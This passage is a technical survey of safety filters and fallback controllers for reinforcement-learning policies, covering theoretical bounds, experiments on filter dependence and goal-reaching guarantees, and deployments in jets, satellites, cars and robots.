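The method works only if the monitor would always accept at least one action. Suppose a robot can earn 1 point by entering a dead end where the monitor rejects every action. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1, entering is worth 1 − 0.9, or 0.1 points. If the alternative earns nothing, the best policy is to enter the dead end and take the penalty, and without the monitor the robot then fails.

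A penalty of 100 would prevent this unless it came at least 44 steps after the reward, when discounting would shrink it to less than 1 point. SAILR's rule avoids the problem because it compares each action with the one the fallback would choose. The monitor always accepts the least risky action in a state, because that action is no riskier than the fallback's choice.

#### The two bounds

The main theorem compares the trained policy π̂, running without the monitor, with any other policy π*, such as the best safe one. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 1:

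return of π* − return of π̂ ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

failure probability of π̂ ≤ Q₀ + min{σ + η, 2γ}/(1 − γ) + ε

The failure probability is discounted. The other terms are:

- P, the probability that the monitor would overrule π* at some point, also discounted;
- ε, the amount by which π̂ falls short of the best return in the penalised process;
- Q₀, the critic's estimate of the fallback's failure probability from the start of a run;
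- η, the monitor's threshold;
- σ, the most by which the critic may understate risk in a single step.

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 points. If the monitor would overrule the best safe policy in 1% of runs, the first bound allows a loss of 2 points plus ε. The term with P disappears if the best policy never fails and the monitor uses the exact safety value of the best possible fallback with η = 0. Oh and colleagues' theorem has a similar condition and also requires the filter to be as permissive as safety allows.

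The safety bound is much weaker in practice because it multiplies σ + η by 100. In one of the paper's experiments, η was 0.08, which adds 8 to the bound on a probability that can't exceed 1. To keep this term at or below 5%, σ + η must be at most 0.0005. ε must also be small, since a policy that falls short by half a point out of 100 could fail in an additional 50% of runs.

A larger penalty reduces the effect of ε on the safety bound, which divides ε by the size of the penalty. In the half-cheetah experiments described below, larger penalties made the final policy safer but lowered its return.

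#### What SAILR achieved

The first test used a simulated point robot that earns reward for following a circle at speed but has to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. Its fallback brakes to a stop. One version of SAILR estimated risk with a neural network, and two others simulated the fallback, one using the robot's correct mass and the other using half of it. Over ten seeds, all three versions earned higher returns than CPO and two other constrained-training methods, were safer after training, and had fewer violations during training.

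The second test used the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that must keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the other methods, and its final return was comparable to CPO's.

One version for the half-cheetah used a simpler monitor that looked only one step ahead. There were no violations in training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without the monitor, probably because the monitor rejected every action in some states, as in the dead end. Monitors that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe without them. A lack of violations in training is therefore poor evidence that a policy will be safe without its monitor.

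These results also depended on a signal that rises as the machine approaches danger. When the point robot's signal was instead 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, only the version with the correct simulator was both safe in training and good at the task.

*CBF-RL* (2025) trained policies with both a barrier-function filter and a reward for safe behaviour. In tests on more than 1,000 random environments, these policies could reach the goal with the filter switched off. Policies trained with the filter alone did well when it was on but much worse when it was off.

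### Whether policies come to depend on the filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured this dependence directly in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 policies, with ten seeds for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. They ran the study partly because published comparisons were often unfair. When they reran some of these comparisons, they found that the unfiltered policies had faced harder starting states or received less tuning. Correcting this removed almost all of the reported advantage of the safe methods.

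The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and must arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches the target.

In a two-dimensional docking task, policies trained using the PPO algorithm and a filter that simulates its fallback docked in 92% of runs with the filter, but only 34% without it. A small penalty for each intervention during training reduced the difference, and policies docked in 73% of runs with the filter and 46% without. In three dimensions, the penalised policies did about equally well with the filter (89%) and without it (92%). On the pendulum task, PPO policies trained with the filter balanced the pendulum in every run even after the filter was removed, whether or not they had been penalised. Hamilton and colleagues conclude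 that policies sometimes become dependent on the filter and that the outcome varies with the random seed.

Success rates also may not show how much a policy depends on the filter. The next table shows results for two-dimensional docking with PPO and a filter that uses a precomputed safe set instead of simulation. The last two columns are averages per run.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps overruled, filter on | Steps over a speed limit, filter off |
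| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 1 | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1 | 1 |
| Filter, recording the executed action | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

The policies in the third row depend on the filter, even though they dock about as often without it. They break a speed limit on 155 of an average 230 steps when it is off. When it is on, it overrules them on 242 of 349 steps, so the fallback chooses most of the actions. The penalised policies in the fourth row almost never need the filter.

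Policies that depend less on the filter may be slower. With the filter on, the penalised policies took an average of 710 steps per run, about twice as many as the unpenalised ones. The unpenalised policies seem to rely on the filter to control their speed, commanding more thrust than is allowed and travelling close to the limit. This is reasonable if the filter is certain to stay on.

The first and third rows are relevant to Oh and colleagues' theorem. Policies that were trained with neither the filter nor a penalty, and had the filter added afterward, docked in 60% of runs, compared with 85% for policies trained with the filter active.

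Whenever the filter intervened, the policies in the last row learned from the fallback's action as if they had chosen it. Recovery RL's relabelling does the opposite, storing the proposed action. Training on the fallback's action gives PPO no evidence about its own rejected proposals, and these policies never docked. On the pendulum, PPO policies trained this way lasted the full 200 steps with the filter and about 65 without it. SAC, which learns from stored data, did not have this problem on the pendulum. But in two-dimensional docking with this filter, SAC succeeded in at most 6% of runs under any set-up, perhaps because the designers had tuned the reward for PPO.

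If violations during training are acceptable, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a filter and penalizing the agent for violations. Otherwise, they recommend training with the filter and penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes. They judge success by performance without the filter, so the case for a penalty is weaker if the filter will always be on.

### Choosing a better substitute

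In the limit that Oh and colleagues' theorem describes, the quality of the fallback's actions does not matter, because the trained policy learns to propose the best safe action itself. But it matters a great deal if the policy was trained elsewhere or the environment has changed since training. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, take future reward into account when choosing substitute actions.

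Their starting point is Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns from steps simulated with a model of the environment. The trained policy has a table Q(s, a) with the expected return of each action in each state. At each time step, the shield does the following:

1. It checks whether the policy's chosen actions are safe for the next N steps. If they are, the machine takes the first of them.
2. If not, it makes a temporary copy of the part of the table that covers nearby states.
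3. It simulates many steps from those states, replacing every unsafe action with a safe one, and updates the copy with the resulting rewards.
4. It picks the best action according to the updated copy, with an occasional random choice.
5. It checks this action again and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to short simulated training inside the filter while the machine waits. The last step guarantees safety if the safety model is correct and the starting state is safe. Jin and colleagues argue that the chosen action also becomes optimal if the model is complete, the environment does not change, N is large enough to cover every reachable state, and the simulated learning runs long enough with suitable settings.

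The shield was tested on two small grid worlds that differed from the ones used in training. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned path. In the other, a gate on the path stayed closed until the third time step. The table shows the number of steps taken divided by the fewest possible.

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining in the new world | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Shield that always stops | never arrives | 1.00 |
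| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Stopping was the best response to a gate that was about to open, but it did not help at a permanent obstacle. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been faster, but a shield that only stops would still have kept the agent waiting. The predictive shield with N = 1 or 2 came within about 6% of the shortest path in both worlds without retraining. Its random choices account for some of the remaining difference, but Jin and colleagues keep them because they help the agent escape loops.

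Looking further ahead takes more computing time. With N = 2, each step in the first world took about 1.8 seconds, more than three times as long as the braking car has between decisions, even though the grids had at most 49 cells. Moving obstacles would make the problem harder, because an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of up to 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half of either grid, so a shield that allowed for every possible position would leave few safe paths.

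## Whether the task still gets finished

The braking car can stay safe forever without reaching its goal. Suppose it is at rest 1 m from the wall and its goal is to stop 0.5 m from it. The task policy proposes full throttle, 5 m/s². After half a second, the car would be 0.375 m from the wall and moving at 2.5 m/s, so it would need 0.625 m to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal and the fallback brakes, which changes nothing because the car is already at rest. At the next step, the task policy receives the same state and proposes full throttle again, with the same result.

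This is a *deadlock*. The monitor correctly rejects full throttle every time, because full throttle would cause a crash. It would accept any acceleration up to about 4.3 m/s², and accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second, then braking at 2 m/s² for another half second, would put the car exactly on its goal. But the task policy never proposes this, and the fallback only brakes.

The same thing happens whenever the car is at rest less than 1.25 m from the wall, because a burst of full throttle and the braking after it together cover 1.25 m. Whether the run can continue therefore depends on where the fallback stops the car.

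The loop occurs only if the task policy always proposes the same action in the same state and the fallback leaves the state unchanged. A policy with enough randomness would eventually propose an acceptable action, which is why Jin and colleagues kept random choices in their shield. Training the policy with the filter active can also help, because full throttle at 1 m then earns no reward. Neither remedy is available for a fixed, deterministic policy trained elsewhere.

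Computer scientists distinguish *safety*, which means that something bad never happens, from *liveness*, which means that something good eventually does. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues point out that robot planning researchers had studied liveness much less than safety. They propose a value function that covers both.

### Reach-avoid values

A state belongs to the *reach-avoid set* if some policy can take the machine from there to the goal set without entering the failure set on the way. This set is different from the overlap between the states that can reach the goal and the states that can stay safe. For example, if a robot can stay out of a forbidden flower bed but can reach its goal only by crossing it, the robot's state is in the overlap but not in the reach-avoid set.

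A state can also be in the reach-avoid set without being recoverable, because the set's definition doesn't cover what happens after the goal is reached. If the car's goal were only to be 0.5 m from the wall, a car passing that point at 10 m/s would reach the goal and then hit the wall 0.05 s later. The goal therefore has to include being at rest.

The *reach-avoid value* combines the safety margin g with a goal margin ℓ, which is zero or positive inside the goal set and negative outside it:

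V(s) = max over policies and times t of min{ ℓ(sₜ), g(s₀), g(s₁), …, g(sₜ) }

V is zero or more exactly when the machine can reach the goal safely. Its Bellman equation is

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }

The inner maximum is the larger of two values, one for counting the present state as the arrival and one for continuing. In either case, the result cannot exceed the present safety margin. Hsu and colleagues write these equations with the signs reversed, so a negative value means success.

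For the car, a suitable goal margin is ℓ = 0.1 − |d − 0.5| − v, with d in metres and v in metres per second. It is positive only when the car is nearly at rest and within 10 cm of its goal. When the car is at rest 1 m from the wall, ℓ is −0.4. The best policy stops the car at 0.5 m, where ℓ is 0.1, and the safety margin never falls below 0.5 m on the way, so V is 0.1.

As with the worst margin, learning requires a discounted version:

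V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(s), g(s) } + γ min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }

Discounting made the worst margin too high, but here it makes the value too low, because a run that ends early may end before the machine arrives. For the parked car, the discounted value is about −0.06 at γ = 0.9, which wrongly implies that the goal can't be reached, and 0.08 at γ = 0.99. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted reach-avoid set always lies inside the true one and grows with γ. Under mild conditions, it approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

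#### Learned reach-avoid values

The proof covers only exact solutions of the equation, but a neural network can err in either direction. In the next table, a false success is a state from which the network predicts a safe arrival but the learned policy fails. A false failure is the reverse.

| Simulated task | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car with a high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
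| Car with a low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker evading a defender | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

Hsu and colleagues treat the learned policy as untrusted and simulate it, as in model predictive shielding, but they require the simulated run to reach the goal safely. If the simulator is accurate, the false-success rate is zero, meaning that the check never predicts success for a run that would fail.

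The attacker's result also depends on how well the simulated defender plays. Hsu and colleagues took states from which the learned attacker had beaten the learned defender and tried 59,049 other sequences of defender moves from each. In 33% of these states, at least one sequence stopped the attacker.

An ordinary reward can also encode the task, with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for colliding, but the result depends on the penalty's size. In a test with a moving point and several obstacles, a penalty as large as the bonus worked reasonably well, while one a tenth of that size made learning much slower. When two thin obstacles blocked the way, policies trained on the reward failed to get around them from the central region. The reach-avoid version got nearly all starting positions right.

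All these tests assume deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely. The algorithm keeps this probability above a required level while reducing the cost of getting there, and it converges to locally optimal policies.

### When the goal stays reachable for ever

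A fallback that drives toward the goal ends the parked car's deadlock. The monitor still rejects full throttle, but the fallback now accelerates at 2 m/s² instead of braking. Half a second later, the monitor rejects full throttle again, and the fallback stops the car at its goal.

Now suppose the task policy keeps proposing zero throttle. The car stays 1 m from the wall, where V is still 0.1, so the monitor accepts the proposal at every step. V indicates that the car can arrive, but it includes no deadline. A filter based on V therefore guarantees that success always remains possible, but the car may never arrive.

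Even when the value is exact, the fallback may stand still instead of driving to the goal. Both actions lead to states with V = 0.1, so a policy that picks the action with the highest value may choose either. Discounting gives driving the higher value, but it does not help when the task policy is what causes the delay.

To guarantee arrival, the scheme has to limit how long the task policy can control the agent, measured either in actions taken or in elapsed time.

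### CALF-Wrapper: limiting the task policy's actions

CALF-Wrapper, the method in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026), limits the number of actions. It starts from a fallback policy that is known to reach the goal and stay there, though perhaps slowly or inefficiently. The task policy has no such guarantee but usually gets more reward. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025) published the first version under the same title.

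CALF stands for "critic as Lyapunov function". A *Lyapunov function* is an energy-like quantity whose steady fall proves that a machine is settling at its target. CALF-Wrapper uses the task policy's ordinary critic in a similar role. This critic estimates future reward, so it contains only the safety information that the reward includes. Most reinforcement learning algorithms already train a critic, so the method needs no further training and no model of the machine.

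#### The rule

The wrapper stores one number, v†, which starts as the critic's value for the initial state. The designer chooses a threshold ν above zero. At step t, the wrapper does the following:

1. If the machine is in the goal set, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's value for the current state is at least v† + ν, the task policy acts and v† rises to the new value.
3. Otherwise, the task policy acts with probability ρₜ, and v† stays the same.
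4. In all remaining cases, the fallback acts.

The task policy thus keeps control while its prospects are clearly improving. The random acceptances in step 3 prevent small dips in the critic's value from shutting it out too early. Their probability is

ρₜ = p λᵗ

where p is the initial probability and λ, which is below 1, determines how quickly it shrinks. The 2026 version added step 1, and the designer can extend it to a larger region around the goal.

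#### Why the machine arrives

The proof shows that the task policy acts only a finite number of times. Suppose the critic's output is capped at 0, its initial value is −200 and ν is 5. Each acceptance in step 2 raises v† by at least 5, and v† can never exceed 0, so there can be at most 200/5 = 40 acceptances, though they may happen at any time in the run.

The expected number of random acceptances is at most p + pλ + pλ² + …, or p/(1 − λ). With p = 1 and λ = 0.99, this bound is 100. Because the expected number is finite, the random acceptances also stop eventually with probability 1. If ρₜ shrank only as 1/(t + 1), the sum would be infinite and this argument would fail.

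Only the fallback acts after the task policy's last action, so if the fallback reaches the goal from every state with probability at least 1 − ε, the combined system does too.

Nobody can tell during a run which action of the task policy is its last, so the last part of the proof fixes a time step k and considers the runs in which only the fallback acts from k on. The probability that a run is of this kind and the machine misses the goal is at most ε. As k increases, these runs eventually include all runs except a set of probability zero, so the overall probability of missing the goal is also at most ε.

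This argument depends on the cap, not on the critic's accuracy. A poor critic may let the task policy act at bad moments, but only a limited number of times. The cap is easy to choose. If no reward is above zero, no true value is either, so capping the critic at 0 removes only impossible estimates.

#### How long arrival can take

"Reaching the goal" here means that the distance to the goal set shrinks towards zero, with no time limit. Malaniya and colleagues also derive time bounds under stronger assumptions, including a known rate at which the fallback approaches the goal.

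Suppose 100 fallback actions in a row always bring the machine close enough to the goal, wherever the task policy could have left it. With λ = 0.99, there is at least a 95% chance that no random acceptance occurs after the first 756 steps. In that case, at most 756 + 40 = 796 task actions can interrupt the fallback, splitting its actions into at most 797 stretches. Within 797 × 100 = 79,700 steps, at least one stretch must reach 100 actions.

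At 50 steps a second, this takes about 27 minutes. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the interruptions come at the worst possible moments.

#### The four simulated tasks

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks:

- swinging a pendulum up with a weak motor and holding it upright;
- swinging up a pole on a moving cart and keeping the cart near the centre;
- steering an underwater vehicle to an opening at the surface, with a contaminated zone in between where each step costs 5 points;
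- driving a robot to a goal, with a moving treasure worth 50 points that it can collect on the way.

They trained the task policies with PPO on the pendulum and cart tasks and with TD3, another standard algorithm, on the other two. The fallbacks for the vehicle and the robot were simple feedback laws that steer them straight toward the goal. The comparison also included constrained training, which limits the probability of missing the goal.

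The next table shows results for well-trained task policies. Each entry gives the average return over 100 runs and, in brackets, the share of those runs that ended in the goal set. The wrapper is in its "Guarded" setting, where the task policy would act in about 10% of steps through random acceptances alone.

| Task | Task policy alone | Fallback alone | CALF-Wrapper | Constrained training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
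| Pendulum | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (100%) |
| Cart and pole | −625 (92%) | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) | −557 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −577 (100%) |

On the treasure task, the wrapper earned 33 points and the fallback −30, and both always reached the goal. The policy from constrained training reached it in 99% of runs. The wrapper can beat both of its policies because they are good at different parts of a run. For example, the task policy can go around the contaminated zone or fetch the treasure, and the fallback can then go on to the goal.

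The return also doesn't reliably show whether the task was finished. In a more permissive setting, where random acceptances let the treasure robot's task policy control at least 70% of the steps on average, the return was 34 points but only 6% of runs reached the goal. The penalty at each step is the distance to the goal, so a robot that has collected the treasure and stays near the goal loses little.

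The wrapper also reached the goal in every run with poorly trained task policies in the Guarded setting, but often with a low return. On the underwater task, its return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone and −5,824 for the task policy alone. Although the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the task policy, the benefit of using the wrapper does. Across the four tasks and six settings of the wrapper, its return was significantly higher than the fallback's in 23 of 24 comparisons with well-trained task policies, but in only one of 24 with poorly trained ones.

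Another test added random noise to the critic, without random acceptances. Every run reached the goal, even when the noise was 200 times as large as ν. The treasure robot's return fell from 23 to −22, close to the fallback's. This fits the proof, since large upward errors quickly push v† towards its cap, after which few further acceptances are possible.

The theorem guarantees little about these runs because the thresholds were so small. On the underwater task ν was 0.04, so with a critic value starting at −200, the task policy could be accepted 5,000 times, but a run had only 1,500 steps. The arrival rates are therefore experimental results, and they drop when the task policy controls too many of the steps. With the poor pendulum policy and the most permissive setting, only 2% of runs ended at the goal.

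#### What the fallback must be able to do

The proof requires a fallback that reaches the goal from every state. Full braking does not qualify, because it leaves the car wherever it stops. If hitting the wall ends the run, no policy qualifies, because a car 8 m from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s cannot avoid hitting it. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to machines that can get into an irrecoverable state. In the tests, the fallbacks reached the goal in every run, which is good evidence but does not cover every state.

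CALF-Wrapper also does not enforce constraints. The underwater vehicle's fallback goes straight through the contaminated zone, and the wrapper allows this because the zone only reduces the reward. Malaniya and colleagues state that their results do not establish collision avoidance, and they leave combining goal-reaching with constraints to future work.

In the simplest case, with deterministic dynamics and an exact simulator, the two kinds of monitor can be combined. The combined monitor would accept a task action only if CALF-Wrapper allowed it and a simulation showed that the fallback could still reach the goal safely. The fallback could then reach the goal safely from every state in the run, and the task policy would act only a finite number of times, so the machine would reach the goal without a failure. However, the combined monitor would lose one of CALF-Wrapper's main advantages,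 which is that it needs no model.

#### Multi-CALF

*Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic for each policy and compares how much each critic's value has risen relative to its own stored value. If the task policy's relative rise is larger, it acts with probability ρₜ; otherwise the fallback acts. Every task action is therefore accepted at random, so the proof needs only the shrinking probabilities and no cap on the critic.

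The comparison divides by the stored value, so an improvement counts as a decline when that value is negative. For example, a rise from −200 to −190 is computed as −5%. This cannot violate the guarantee, but it can give control to the wrong policy.

In a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the combination earned an average of 1,719, compared with 1,684 and 1,632 for the two policies alone. Its 35-point gain over the better policy is smaller than its standard deviation of 54. The policy used as the fallback was an ordinary policy trained with PPO, with no proof that it reaches any goal, so the experiment tested the mixing rule but not the guarantee.

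### Handing over when time runs out

A system can use a clock to guarantee that it arrives by a deadline. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies machines that must never spend more than T seconds at a time outside a certain set of states. For example, a drone might need to see a beacon every few seconds to keep track of its position.

An ordinary safety filter would keep the drone within sight of a beacon at all times, which can make the task impossible. In the paper's simplest example, a drone has to travel along a line from 0 to 14.1. Stretches with a position signal alternate with stretches without one, and each is about 3.1 units long. A filter that never lets the drone lose the signal stops it at the end of the first stretch.

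The liveness filter has two parts. A control barrier function keeps the drone in states from which the fallback would bring it back to the set in T_b seconds. It adjusts the task policy's actions as little as possible. A clock measures how long the drone has been outside the set, and the fallback takes over when the clock reaches

T − T_b

At that moment, the time left equals the time the fallback needs, so the drone returns by the deadline and the clock resets to zero. The task policy can use all the remaining time for anything, including detours that don't count as progress under any safety value.

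In a simulated race with two gates and seven beacons, T was 6 s and T_b was 2.2 s, so the fallback took over whenever the drone had gone 3.8 s without a beacon in view. This happened twice. Near the first gate, the drone climbed and levelled out to see a beacon, and near the second it descended to see another. It passed through both gates and never went more than 6 s without seeing a beacon.

The theorem guarantees that the drone keeps seeing beacons, but whether it passes the gates still depends on the task policy. The same clock would, however, work for a task that has to be finished only once, if the set is the goal and T is the deadline. The parked car's goal-seeking fallback needs 1 s to reach the goal. With a one-minute deadline, a task policy that proposes standing still could keep control for 59 s, after which the fallback would complete the trip.

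This guarantee is stronger than CALF-Wrapper's because it includes a deadline, but the designer needs an accurate model to predict where the fallback will take the system in T_b seconds. The proof also assumes there are no disturbances. A gust that delayed the fallback by half a second could make the drone miss its deadline, because the handover leaves no time to spare. Van Wijk and colleagues demonstrated the method in one simulated race, with a drone that moves only in a vertical plane.

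### Planning a substitute that makes progress

CALF-Wrapper and the clock both need a fallback that can do the task. Many machines have only a fallback that keeps them safe, such as braking or hovering. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) observes that such fallbacks often hinder progress on the task in ordinary model predictive shielding. Its method adds a planner. When the monitor rejects an action, the planner looks for a safe substitute that makes progress in the short term and is expected to earn a high long-term reward.

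For the parked car, the planner could choose any acceleration up to about 4.3 m/s² and would find that 2 m/s² leads to the goal. The deadlock would end after one rejection, even though neither the task policy nor the braking fallback can end it alone.

The task policy also learns during training from the actions the planner substitutes for its own. These are better examples than an ordinary fallback's actions because the planner chooses them for task progress as well as safety. Banerjee and colleagues report that training converges to policies that perform well and are safe in practice.

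The safety guarantee is the same kind as in ordinary model predictive shielding, but there is no comparable guarantee that the robot will reach its goal. A planner that looks only a short distance ahead may steer the robot into a dead end because the goal is just behind the wall. The planner also acts only after the shield rejects an action, so a task policy that always proposes standing still would never trigger it.

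## Policy replacement in aircraft, cars, robots and language-model agents

Most results so far come from simulators, where a crash does no physical damage. Engineers also use policy replacement on fighter jets, cars and robots, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models that act on a user's behalf. The table lists the main systems and the evidence that each one is safe.

| System | Task policy | Fallback | Trigger | Evidence |
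| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-62A test jet | AI pilot | automatic recovery, then a human pilot | any of over 200 limits | flight tests |
| STARS satellites | learned controller | corrected action or backup controller | action that would break a constraint | proofs for simplified models, simulation |
| Mercedes-Benz CLA | end-to-end neural network | classical driving software | low confidence | company's description |
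| Corridor rover | learned controller | speed limits, then a stop | obstacle within a set distance | tests on the robot |
| IndyNXT racing car | planner on an aggressive line | planner on a cautious line | predicted exit from a recovery tube | conditional proof, one 30-minute run |
| ReGuard | any language model | small language model trained for safety | learned safety value | simulation |

### Fighter jets with a safety pilot

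The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out new flight controls. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the US defence research agency, installed machine-learning agents that could fly it. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, the jet's fallback is a system of "safety trips" that dates from the 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

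The automatic stage gives the pilot time to take over. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things still seem to get worse just after a trip and then slowly improve. The limits therefore have to leave room for the recovery, just as the braking monitor has to leave the car room to stop. Gray also said that every AI test flight had been rated no riskier than normal F-16 flying, and credited the trips with this.

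In 2023, the AI flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the safety pilots could disengage the AI but did not need to during the dogfights. This does not cover automatic trips, which would show how often the AI approached a limit. The sample is also small. Even if all 21 test flights had included a dogfight, the true rate of pilot interventions could be as high as 13% of flights at the 95% confidence level.

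In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A's AI took on a new task, intercepting a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. The AI also locked onto the target, which human operators had done in the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* also mentions a second programme that tested enhanced safety rules, but doesn't say how often safety systems tripped or pilots intervened in either programme.

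DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 converted under the VENOM programme. The pilot switches between human and AI control by hand. The announcement doesn't mention automatic switching or the number of interventions, so as described, the pilot is the monitor. A person may be too slow for some manoeuvres. In the 2023 dogfights, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, at which they would meet in 1.1 seconds.

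Automatic ground collision avoidance, an older system, protects the aircraft from mistakes by a human pilot. It compares a predicted escape manoeuvre with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to pass the last point at which the manoeuvre would clear the ground, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. Like model predictive shielding, the system checks the safety of the fallback rather than the safety of the pilot's actions.

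### Satellites that inspect other satellites

After a series of faults in 2005, the US spacecraft DART collided with a satellite it was meant to meet without human help. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a three-year US Air Force programme that puts a safety filter around neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to inspect another satellite or dock with it.

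Ordinary spacecraft already have a crude fallback called safe mode, which interrupts the mission after a fault while the spacecraft charges from its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. The STARS filter is designed to keep the mission going while enforcing 14 constraints, on matters such as collisions, speed, temperature, battery charge and pointing sensors at the Sun. It enforces most of them with control barrier functions. For constraints that cannot take this form, such as a limit on total fuel use, it switches to a backup controller.

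Satellites also have an unusually good fallback, because one can wait on certain closed elliptical paths around another without using fuel or colliding. One STARS constraint also requires that, if the thrusters fail at any moment, the satellite can coast for an extended time without a collision, which makes doing nothing a safe fallback throughout the mission. The braking car's safety proof, by contrast, assumes that the brakes work.

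An operator can change the limits, rank the constraints by priority or turn some of them off. Any guarantee covers only the constraints left on. The ranking matters when two constraints conflict, for example if the satellite can charge its battery only by pointing a sensitive sensor at the Sun.

STARS has produced proofs for simplified models of satellite motion and results from simulation. The programme also built a laboratory where drones imitate satellites. The STARS mission is hypothetical, and the filter has not protected a satellite in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues report that the networks can come to depend on the filter, as Hamilton and colleagues also found.

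The programme also tried to do without a filter. With researchers at Stanford, it proved that one neural network, controlling a satellite in two dimensions, would always dock it from anywhere in a bounded region, and never at an unsafe speed. Hobbs and colleagues say that such proofs still work only for systems with few inputs and outputs and simple dynamics.

### The Mercedes-Benz CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses driving software from NVIDIA. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes an end-to-end neural network, which goes directly from sensor data to driving decisions, running in parallel with a "classical safety stack".

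At a trade show in 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" goes back to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). A diagram in NVIDIA's Halos product brief similarly has labels for a validated end-to-end plan, a fallback plan, and "Anomalies and Uncertainty".

Neither Kani's article nor Huang's remarks specify how the evaluator measures confidence, what level triggers the switch or when the network regains control. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the classical software would still have time to stop the car when it takes over, because the network's confidence does not measure whether the car can still recover. The network might be confident about holding 10 m/s at 14 m from a wall, or unsure about a strange sculpture beside an empty road.

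Outside assessments do not settle this question. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessment programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025 out of 49 models. Its score combines crash protection with features such as automatic emergency braking, so a high score is good evidence about the car as a whole but is not a specific test of the handover. NVIDIA also describes the system as level 2 driver assistance, which means the human driver must supervise it and is the final fallback.

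### A pendulum and a rover

Sha's rule that faults in complex software must not affect the simple controller is hard to follow when both run on the same chip. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) separate the two with a hypervisor, a program that divides a chip into isolated virtual computers. The neural network runs under ordinary Linux on one virtual computer. The monitor, the fallback controller and the connection to the motors are on the other, so they keep working if the Linux side crashes or an attacker takes it over.

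Their first machine is a pole balanced on a rotating arm. The monitor combines the four state variables into an instability index, and the fallback, a simple linear controller, should recover from any state with an index below 1. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 or the network's output is late. It returns control once the index is below 0.1, and the gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. In a demonstration, someone pushed the pole, the fallback steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

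This monitor checks the current state but not the next one, the same shortcut that would make the braking car crash from 14 m. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs a one-step prediction, but they left it out because computing time was limited and the index is conservative. The evidence for the pendulum is therefore experimental. They never saw a failure in their experiments, and when they sampled the edge of the region with the model's parameters varied by 5%, they found no state from which the fallback failed.

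The pendulum needs a new command every 4 ms, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 ms, which left little margin. A cycle longer than 4 ms would reduce performance but not safety, because the fallback would act instead.

The second machine is a rover that drives along a 20 m corridor with two bends. Its task policy was trained in simulation and commands at most 1 m/s. A laser sensor measures the distance to obstacles in three directions, and the monitor divides the space around the rover into three zones. The monitor caps the speed at 1.5 m/s if an obstacle is in the outer zone and at 1 m/s if it is in the middle zone. If an obstacle is in the inner zone, the rover stops, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the task policy can drive again.

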